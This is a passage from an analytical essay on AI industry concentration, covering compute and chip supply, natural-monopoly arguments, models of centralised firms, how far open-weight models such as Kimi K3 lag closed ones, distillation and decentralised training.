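Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five years. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also predicted that use would become concentrated in the leading companies, with the largest two or three each reaching a share of 15–20%.

This growth has to slow once the leaders use most of the chips, because they can then grow only about as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that to keep quadrupling, they would need the industry's capital spending, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually. It thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. A developer could also grow by outbidding its rivals for existing chips, but that would leave them with fewer.

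### Further up the supply chain

Even fewer firms supply the chips. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites a Wells Fargo estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs, such as the H100, in early 2024. That figure overstates Nvidia's share of AI chips because it leaves out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* tracks five major vendors: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

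Most chip designers pay another company to manufacture their chips, usually Taiwan's TSMC. Its share of contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The figure covers older and simpler chips as well as the advanced ones that AI needs. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributes the industry's record revenue partly to tight supply of the advanced processes. Intel and Samsung compete with TSMC in advanced chipmaking. Both had products made with 2-nanometre processes, the newest generation, on the market in early 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third quarter, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

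AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data fast enough to keep them busy. Three companies supply practically all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (SamMobile, 2026; figures are rounded). Samsung had only 15% a year earlier, so a market with three sellers can still be fairly competitive. Newcomers can also enter the wider market for computer memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows the Chinese company CXMT's share rising from 4% to 10% in a year.

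A bottleneck among suppliers makes AI developers less independent of each other than they look. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, find concentration both within and across the layers of the supply chain. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. For example, someone who leaves Google's Gemini for Anthropic's Claude may still be using Google's chips. Such a bottleneck does not by itself favour one developer over another, since a supplier normally gains from having several customers.

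### The case for a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is that C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) however we split Q between two firms. This happens, for example, when a product is expensive to create and cheap to supply:

average cost = fixed cost ÷ output + running cost per unit

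A fixed cost is the same whether a firm has one customer or a billion, so the average cost falls as output grows. *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (Narechania, 2022) applied this to AI, with training as the fixed cost and answers as the output. Korinek and Vipra add that one model can edit text, plan holidays and find errors in code, so a developer can spread the fixed cost over many industries as well as many customers.

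Suppose two firms each spend $6 billion a year building models and $50 a year serving each customer. The large firm has 200 million customers and the small one has 50 million.

| | Large firm | Small firm | One firm serving everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 200 million | 50 million | 250 million |
| Fixed cost per customer | $30 | $120 | $24 |
| Running cost per customer | $50 | $50 | $50 |
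| Average cost | $80 | $170 | $74 |

If both charge $100, the large firm makes $4 billion a year and the small one loses $3.5 billion. The large firm can spend its profit on a better model and take more customers. Two firms also cost $24.5 billion to run, compared with $18.5 billion for one, because the second firm must pay to build its own model.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the size of the fixed cost matters only in relation to demand. If each firm in the example had ten times as many customers, their average costs would be $53 and $62. The small firm could survive despite its higher costs if some people preferred its product. For the real market, Goldstein and Salib compare about $1 billion for training GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion for running OpenAI's models and more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025.

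This comparison leaves out the research behind the training run, which is most of the fixed cost. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and training. With a reported cloud bill of $16 billion, that suggests a fixed cost of about $8 billion in compute alone, or about 60% of revenue. On those figures, the argument for natural monopoly looks much stronger than Goldstein and Salib allow.

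The market has since grown a great deal, and Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in a single quarter of 2026. But developers also raised their spending on research. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton showed why a growing market may not support more firms. If companies can win customers by spending more on quality, a larger market gives each of them a reason to spend more, so the fixed cost grows with demand. An AI developer's fixed cost depends largely on what its rivals spend, unlike a railway's, which depends mostly on engineering. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether the required investment or the expected profits will grow faster, and the number of developers the market can support depends on which does.

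Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that companies that follow the leader can build models for less. If the small firm in the example waits and builds a slightly older model for $1 billion, its average cost falls to $70, below the large firm's $80. They compare AI to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months, so that anyone could build a rival line cheaply a few years after the first. Their main example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, while the weaker GPT-4 had cost OpenAI over $100 million. They acknowledge that the $5 million excludes research. Such followers keep down the price of older capabilities but don't threaten the leader's hold on customers who need the newest ones.

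### Why there are still several developers

When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in September 2023, they described OpenAI as the market's clear leader. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models better than the original GPT-4. Users comparing answers from the two best-rated models would prefer the top model's only about 55% of the time. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in under twenty months, and prices have kept falling since. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut each other until prices barely cover running costs.

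Price wars are good evidence that firms have rivals now, but those rivals may not last. At a price of $50, each firm in the example would lose its whole $6 billion every year, and eventually one of them would run out of money. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms competed fiercely and lost heavily for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Anthropic's recent accounts are more encouraging. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 nearly covered all its operating expenses, including research, so at least one developer was charging well above its running costs while it still had strong competitors.

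Social networks tend towards monopoly because each user makes the network more valuable to the others. This effect is much weaker for AI models. A new ChatGPT user brings little benefit to anyone else, except that the company can train on more conversations. Goldstein and Salib argue that these conversations matter less now that developers improve their models mainly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Customers also have different tastes, and some might pay for one model to write code and another to do mathematics.

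Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) takes the opposite view of how easily customers can leave. Developers build software around the particular features of a closed model, one whose owner keeps the weights private, which makes switching costly and risky. When OpenAI changed the way programs connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced expensive migrations. Brookings also cites a finding that closed models have about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open ones are often cheaper. This is reasonable evidence that customers stay with closed models, but not that they stay with one company. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Much of that may have been new demand, but such growth would have been hard to achieve in a market locked in to OpenAI.

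Renting also helps keep the number of developers up, because it lets a company compete without first building data centres. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor SpaceX for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 was about half of the compute that SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX also rents chips to Google.

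A developer that rents computing power is still vulnerable to its suppliers. Google, Amazon and SpaceX all supply Anthropic and also build their own models. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use its position to "strangle" OpenAI. OpenAI has since signed with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, which greatly reduces that danger. But developers looking for more suppliers are all bidding for the same chips, and Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of a GPU had risen by about 30% in 2026.

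Investors have backed challengers to much richer companies. In 2017 Google had the money and the computing infrastructure, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design used in today's language models. Goldstein and Salib say it was then the obvious candidate to become a monopolist, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three best-rated models within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market, though very few people can spend as much as Musk.

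Many of the investors in AI developers are also their suppliers or competitors. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in OpenAI, Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and several of these companies hold stakes in more than one developer. They have some reason to keep several developers in business, because a chip company or cloud provider with only one big customer would be in a weak position. OpenAI evidently saw such investments as a threat, since it asked its investors in October 2024 not to fund its rivals.

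Newcomers can hire staff away from the leaders, but they usually have to pay more, because researchers want to work where there is plenty of compute. Hiring can also remove a competitor. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Korinek and Vipra suspect that smaller developers made such deals because they saw that the market could support fewer and fewer of them.

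A competitive market would not necessarily disperse power. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four AI companies have automated about 6% of all production. Each takes in $10 trillion a year, but competition is so fierce that it keeps only 1% as profit. Customers would get an excellent deal, but the four companies would still do a large part of the world's work, and anyone all four refused to serve would be in serious trouble.

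### Large organisations and scattered knowledge

AI could also help companies in other industries grow very large. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot. A shopkeeper knows what the neighbourhood wants this week, and much of that never gets into a report. The same problem limits large firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can weaken this limit by turning local knowledge into data that a headquarters can collect and by letting the headquarters process far more of it.

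Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. Each café's owner decides whatever the contracts leave open. Everyone then chooses how much effort to put in, such as learning local tastes, and afterwards they bargain over the proceeds. A manager who owns the café can walk away from the bargaining and still earn something, which gives the manager more reason to put in effort. A headquarters that owns both cafés can coordinate them, which may make everyone's effort more productive.

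Two numbers describe this trade-off. The coordination multiplier λ (at least 1) is the factor by which joint direction of the cafés raises the value of extra effort. The autonomy parameter α (between 0 and 1) is the share of that value a manager could get alone, without the headquarters. Let G be the value of a manager's extra effort when all three parties cooperate, and v its value when the manager works with the headquarters and only one café. The manager's reward for the extra effort is then:

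- if the headquarters owns both cafés: G/3 + λv/6
- if the manager owns the café: G/3 + v/6 + αv/2

The fractions come from the Shapley value, a rule that gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. Central ownership gives the manager the larger reward when λ > 1 + 3α. For example, if a manager could get 20% of the value alone, coordination must raise the value of effort by more than 60%. The headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better whenever this condition holds, and can be better even when it doesn't.

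Hayek's point applies when headquarters cannot obtain what the managers know. Each café is then useless to headquarters without its own manager, so owning the second café adds nothing to what headquarters can do with the first manager. The gain from λ drops out of the bargaining, the manager's ability to walk away is still valuable, and local ownership is always better. If AI can record the managers' knowledge and pass it on, the original condition applies again and central ownership can be better.

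A headquarters also has limited attention. With N cafés, of which it can properly process only K, the condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can keep track of 10 cafés needs a λ above 12, which is hardly plausible. It needs about 2.4 if it can track 50, and about 1.2 if it can track all 100. An AI that reads every café's sales, stock and messages would raise K, the number headquarters can track, without changing the cafés themselves.

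The argument fails where these conditions don't hold. Coordination may bring little benefit, or managers may do nearly as well alone. Some knowledge is hard to record, such as what a skilled person picks up from a customer's face, and AI systems may do badly in rare situations with few examples to learn from. Distance matters when decisions must be very fast. A rover on Mars, for example, cannot wait up to about 45 minutes for a reply from Earth. People may also insist on a human judge or pilot, and the law may require one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves, though they acknowledge that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods.

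Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that knowledge can also spread from headquarters to independent firms, a possibility that deserves more weight than they give it. A chain's headquarters may be good at purchasing, accounting and forecasting demand, but if a model can supply the same skills for a small fee, an independent café has less reason to join the chain. They reply that a headquarters would still have the advantage when coordination matters a lot, which seems right for a delivery network but doubtful for a restaurant.

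Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence mostly from older technology. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retail has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These cases make it plausible that easier access to information favours large firms, but cheap imports, mergers and lax competition policy could also have contributed to the rise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

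If the argument is right, retail or banking could become more concentrated even with a dozen AI developers competing to serve them. But for Anthropic to become the only private company in the world, as in Baker's story, it would need both a lasting lead in AI and the ability to run every kind of business from the centre better than local owners could.

### From several rivals to one

At the end of 2025 at least five developers had compute on a similar scale, and none of them used much more than a tenth of the world's total. These few firms had a great deal of power, but none could dictate to the others. That would change most directly if an owner of chips stopped renting them out. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s and used about 1.6 million of them for DeepMind. If it had given DeepMind all of them, DeepMind would have had nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI, and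 Anthropic would have lost one of its main suppliers. But Google would also have lost its cloud revenue and the AI systems behind its search and advertising businesses, so it had a strong reason not to do this unless the gain were enormous.

A financial crash could also reduce the number of competitors. Developers that rent chips under long contracts have to pay even if their revenue falls short, and a company like Google, with profits from other businesses, could outlast them and take over their staff and chips cheaply.

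Korinek and Vipra describe a less familiar danger, which they call an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with the best model can use it to do research on the next one, so it improves faster than its rivals and gets further ahead. A follower that goes through the same acceleration six months later stays six months behind, but the gap in capability widens as progress speeds up. If capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. The loop weakens if each advance is harder to find than the last. The leader would also have to use its advantage to get something lasting, such as control of the chips its rivals rent, before they caught up.

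## How open-weight models keep up, and how far behind they are

A developer's lead loses its value once rivals reach the same level, and some do so with far less compute. In January 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that publishes the weights of its models, released Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5.8×10^24 FLOP, little more than 1% of the compute behind Grok 4, which xAI had released six months earlier. The two models have almost the same score on Epoch AI's index of general capability (148 and 147). Grok 4 used far more compute than that level required, since OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 a month later with perhaps an eighth as much. But Kimi K2.5 used less than a tenth of GPT-5's compute. Epoch AI marks its compute figures for both American models as speculative.

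### What followers can copy

Much of what a developer needs to know has been published, including the design of the transformer and the findings of Hoffmann's team. The leading American companies now publish far less about how they train their models, but open-weight developers still share their methods. Along with the weights of Kimi K3, Moonshot released a technical report on its methods and three pieces of its training software, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*. Moonshot says that it had limited compute and that its new methods get about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute as those behind Kimi K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* argues that all developers gain when a company short of compute invents something and publishes it. Because the leaders gain too, published methods don't necessarily shorten the lag.

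A follower also learns which ideas work. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1, which it previewed in September 2024, but the results showed that reasoning models worked. In January 2025 DeepSeek matched several of the preview's test scores with R1, whose weights it published. DeepSeek still had to find its own method, but it could put its limited compute into an idea that OpenAI had already shown to be worth the money. DeepSeek was also lucky in its timing. This kind of training was new and the first gains were cheap, as the blogger Zvi points out in *On Kimi K3*.

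Some knowledge spreads when people move between organizations. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and developed language models with Google researchers before starting the company in 2023. Someone who has worked at a leading developer knows which experiments failed, which companies rarely publish. But this knowledge goes out of date quickly and is of little use without enough chips to apply it.

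### Distillation

A developer can also train its own model, the student, directly from a stronger model, the teacher. This is called distillation.

1. The developer collects a large number of prompts that call for the skills it wants the student to have.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers.
3. It throws out the bad ones. A program can check whether code runs or a sum is right, and another model can grade the rest.
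4. It trains the student to predict the stored answers one fragment at a time, just as in ordinary training.
5. It usually continues with reinforcement learning, which can make the student better than the answers it copied.

In the original version, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google described in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its choices. If the teacher gives each possible next fragment i a probability pᵢ, and the student gives it qᵢ, training minimises:

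loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the teacher gives "doctor" 60% and "physician" 30%, the student can learn from that one example that the two words are nearly interchangeable. Customers of a hosted model usually see only the fragment the teacher produced, so the loss reduces to −log q for that fragment and the student needs many more examples. Many operators also hide the model's full working, which would be some of the best training material.

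Even so, the answers are cheap compared with the research behind the teacher. A million worked answers of 10,000 fragments each would cost $150,000 at the price Moonshot charges for Kimi K3's output, $15 per million fragments. Alderson notes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that the main requirement is a student that is already strong. A few billion fragments of answers cannot replace the trillions of fragments that a model first learns from. The student also learns little about subjects that the teacher refuses to discuss.

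In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On September 8 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar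 with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

For Kimi K3, at least, the second view is more convincing. Zvi thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, but that this is far from a full explanation. He quotes Dean Ball, who writes that distillation can't explain away the model's performance. Ball is a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, so he would have some reason to stress copying. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weak in cybersecurity. One version of this theory is that Anthropic's Fable 5 refuses so many requests in that field that its outputs offered little to train on. That is possible, but K3 would have the same weakness if Moonshot had simply put less cybersecurity into its training.

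Distillation, like the other shortcuts, depends on someone else paying to develop frontier models. If the leading companies stopped, followers would have no better model to learn from, no new proof that an expensive idea works, and fewer experienced people to hire. They would still improve, since they make discoveries of their own, but they would also have to pay for the failed experiments. The low cost of following is therefore a poor guide to what leading would cost them. Zvi expects that switching from following to leading would be a huge, difficult and expensive change for China's developers.

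### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised to release the weights within eleven days. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model. It is a mixture of experts: most of its weights are in groups called experts, and it uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each fragment of text. About 104 billion weights are active at a time, according to the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Each answer therefore takes much less computing than the model's total size suggests, but whoever runs it must keep all the weights loaded. Moonshot recommends using at least 64 chips for this.

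K3 did best where people judged its work by eye. The testing site Arena shows users answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers there preferred K3 to every leading American model for building web pages and other interfaces. In Arena's general text ranking, K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI placed the model behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience". A few of the scores it published are below, with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, for comparison.

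| Test | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 46.2 |
| SWE Marathon (long programming jobs) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | not given |
| GDPval-AA (office work, rating) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 | 1514 |

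Moonshot ran K3 at its highest effort setting, and the models did not all use the same supporting software, so small differences between them mean little. But K3 was a large improvement on GLM-5.2, which was only a month old.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Zvi disagreed, putting the lag at four months or more and guessing six. K3 was still behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on April 7, so the lag could hardly be under three months. An unofficial early score on Epoch AI's index put K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, exactly where the earlier trend of Chinese models pointed. That placed it about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic but ahead of Google,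 Meta and SpaceX.

The first government tests also suggested a substantial gap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested K3's cybersecurity skills on Moonshot's service before the weights were released, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. One test measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in a web browser's software. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious level of success, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

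The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network, in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. K3 finished the exercise in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two strongest American models. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so these results don't show what K3 could do against a well-protected company. UK AISI and CAISI call their findings preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests. They switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure those models' full ability, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

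Moonshot released the weights on July 27, a download of 1.56 terabytes. Seven companies were soon offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different hosts, mostly at Moonshot's own price, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The licence lets people use, change, share and sell the model, with two main conditions from Moonshot AI:

- A company that sells access to language models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months, must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.
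- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

Neither condition applies to a company that uses the model only internally, or to anyone who accesses it through Moonshot or a host Moonshot has certified. The licence for Kimi K2, released a year earlier, added only the display rule to a standard permissive licence. Most people can still do as they like with K3, but a large cloud company needs Moonshot's consent to sell it.

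Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn and released its weights in early November. It is the same size as K3 but had more reinforcement learning for programming, financial research and long tasks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Huawei announced that the model would run on its AI chips.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its dated estimates of how far behind open-weight models are. AISI published its own estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. CAISI has tested individual models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the strongest open-weight model before K3. An analysis posted to an online forum in 2026 drew on 17 benchmarks.

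| Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general index, average since January | 4 |
| Forum analysis, 2026 | public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Forum analysis, 2026 | private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | about 4 |
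| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 |

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. The owners of private benchmarks keep their questions secret, but public questions can slip into a model's training data, and a developer can train a model on similar problems until its scores rise faster than its general ability. For each score on a benchmark, usually in steps of five percentage points, the forum analysis measured the time between the first closed model to pass it and the first open-weight model to do so. This lag was nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones.

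CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how this can happen with a single model. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public test, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On CAISI's own unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it scored well below even Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test. Leaked questions may not be the whole explanation, because GPQA Diamond has become too easy to separate strong models and the two tests measure different skills.

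Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions from a model's developer often send them to another company that hosts the model, and some hosts run models slightly incorrectly, which can lower their scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled and checking that this setup reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores.

A second reason for the spread is that closed models improve in jumps. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, at 151.6, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. It came out eight months after GPT-5 and five months after Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag depends on which model we compare it with. The margins of error are wider than the differences between these scores.

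CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from such a match on nine benchmarks in five fields, which found the model about level with GPT-5, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* lists mathematics, software engineering and natural science as the model's strongest areas. The eight-month figure describes one model, which may not be the best open-weight model on every task, while Epoch AI's four-month figure is an average for whichever open-weight models were best at the time.

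Longer tasks tend to show a longer lag. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the best models of four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI has few such simulations, so it treats the second result as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked security skills or the ability to keep a long plan going. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes this pattern to suggest that open-weight models can look strong but apply their skills less well to new situations. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but CAISI's unpublished test is consistent with this interpretation.

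Estimates differ on whether the lag is growing. AISI had found lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so on its tests the lag has shrunk. Epoch AI's general figure rose from three months to four. The forum analysis found that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

A shorter lag may not mean a smaller gap in ability, because progress has sped up. Zvi thinks AISI's older and newer figures represent roughly similar amounts of progress. Epoch AI expressed the four-month lag of early 2026 as eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

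The best open-weight models of late 2026 seem to be about half a year behind the best closed models, with a shorter lag on familiar tests and a longer one on hard, unfamiliar work. This estimate measures only the age of the closed models that open-weight models can match today, so we can't use it to predict how long they will take to match today's best closed models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its results when open-weight models would repeat them.

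### Models kept inside the companies

These measurements cover only models that outsiders have been able to test, and the leading companies have stronger ones. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal.

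To find the full lag, we would have to add the time that the leader has held its model back:

full lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If an American company uses a model internally for five months before releasing it, and an open-weight developer matches it six months after that release and publishes at once, the full lag is eleven months. Followers usually hold their models back for less time. Moonshot released K3's weights eleven days after it began selling access to the model, and Zvi describes DeepSeek as shipping R1 as soon as it was at all viable.

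Secrecy can make the measured lag smaller than the real one. If the leading companies stopped releasing models, open-weight developers would catch up with the last public ones in about half a year, and the measured lag would fall to zero while the companies kept improving theirs in private. The hidden models would also be harder to catch up with, because outsiders couldn't distil them or learn from their results. Outsiders don't know how large the hidden lead is now, so the half-year estimate is best treated as a minimum.

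### Training a model over the internet

If keeping up depends on somebody else's frontier models, many people could instead pool their computers and train a model together. Ordinary training is badly suited to this. Each machine works on different text, but after every step they all exchange and average their proposed adjustments so that their weights stay the same. For a model with 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, this means sending about 20 gigabytes per step. That is quick inside a data centre, but it would take almost half an hour over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

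In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which machines rarely communicate:

1. Every machine starts with a copy of the same weights.
2. Each one trains its copy on its own text for a few hundred steps without contacting the others.
3. It then sends back the total change in its weights.
4. A coordinator averages the changes, updates the shared weights and sends out new copies.

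In a slightly simplified form, the update is:

new θ = θ + η × (1/K) × Σ(θₖ − θ)

θ stands for the shared weights, θₖ for machine k's weights after local training, K for the number of machines and η for the size of the update. With 500 local steps between exchanges, the machines send 1/500 as much data as they would by exchanging after every step. Douillard's team found that eight groups of machines could train this way about as well as with constant communication. But if the copies train separately for too long, their weights diverge and the average becomes less useful, which limits the saving.

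Late in 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1 on computers spread across several continents. The model has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion fragments of text. By the spring of 2026, the largest well-documented run of this kind was Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights and about 1.1 trillion fragments. At six operations per weight per fragment, it took around 4.8×10^23 FLOP. Training Kimi K2.5 took twelve times as much computation, and training Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much.

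Memory is an obstacle too. A million volunteers whose graphics cards each had a tenth of an H100's power could in theory complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about five and a half months. But in DiLoCo each participant needs enough memory for the whole model, as Toth and Oprisa (2026) point out in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, and K3's weights alone fill 1.56 terabytes. The authors' start-up is developing an alternative that divides the model into blocks and gives each block its own training objective, so a participant needs to train only one.

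On a small model, Toth and Oprisa's method reached a loss of 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary training. In a simulation of machines on the internet, it did as well as perfectly coordinated training when 86% of updates arrived in time, but took almost five times as long. The model learned nothing when no updates arrived in time. The researchers ran most of these tests on one machine or a small group, so it is still unclear whether the method works near the scale of frontier models.

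Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because machines can generate and check attempts separately for long periods. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, this way in 2025. But the project started from an open-weight model that Alibaba had already trained, so the volunteers still depended on a company to pay for the first and largest part of the work.

### Who pays for open weights

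Most of the strongest open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Google and OpenAI also publish some, but Alderson generally ranks them behind the Chinese ones. All these developers are commercial, and it is unusual for a business to give away a product that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

Investors currently cover much of the cost. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, less than it spent on research compute in the year to mid-2025. Its stock market value was $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 and about $65 billion in mid-July, according to CAISI. Zvi reports that after K3's success, Moonshot told investors it planned to list in Hong Kong within six months. Alderson raises the possibility that the Chinese state also subsidises some developers. Investors can wait for profits, but they presumably expect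 some eventually.

The companies also have practical reasons for releasing weights. Ball argues that few people would pay for a model from China that is not quite the best, and that Chinese developers lack the chips to serve many customers. A free model wins users and attention that a hosted one would not. But both of Ball's reasons weaken as a developer succeeds, because a company whose model is nearly as good as the leader's can charge for it, and one with more chips can serve its own customers.

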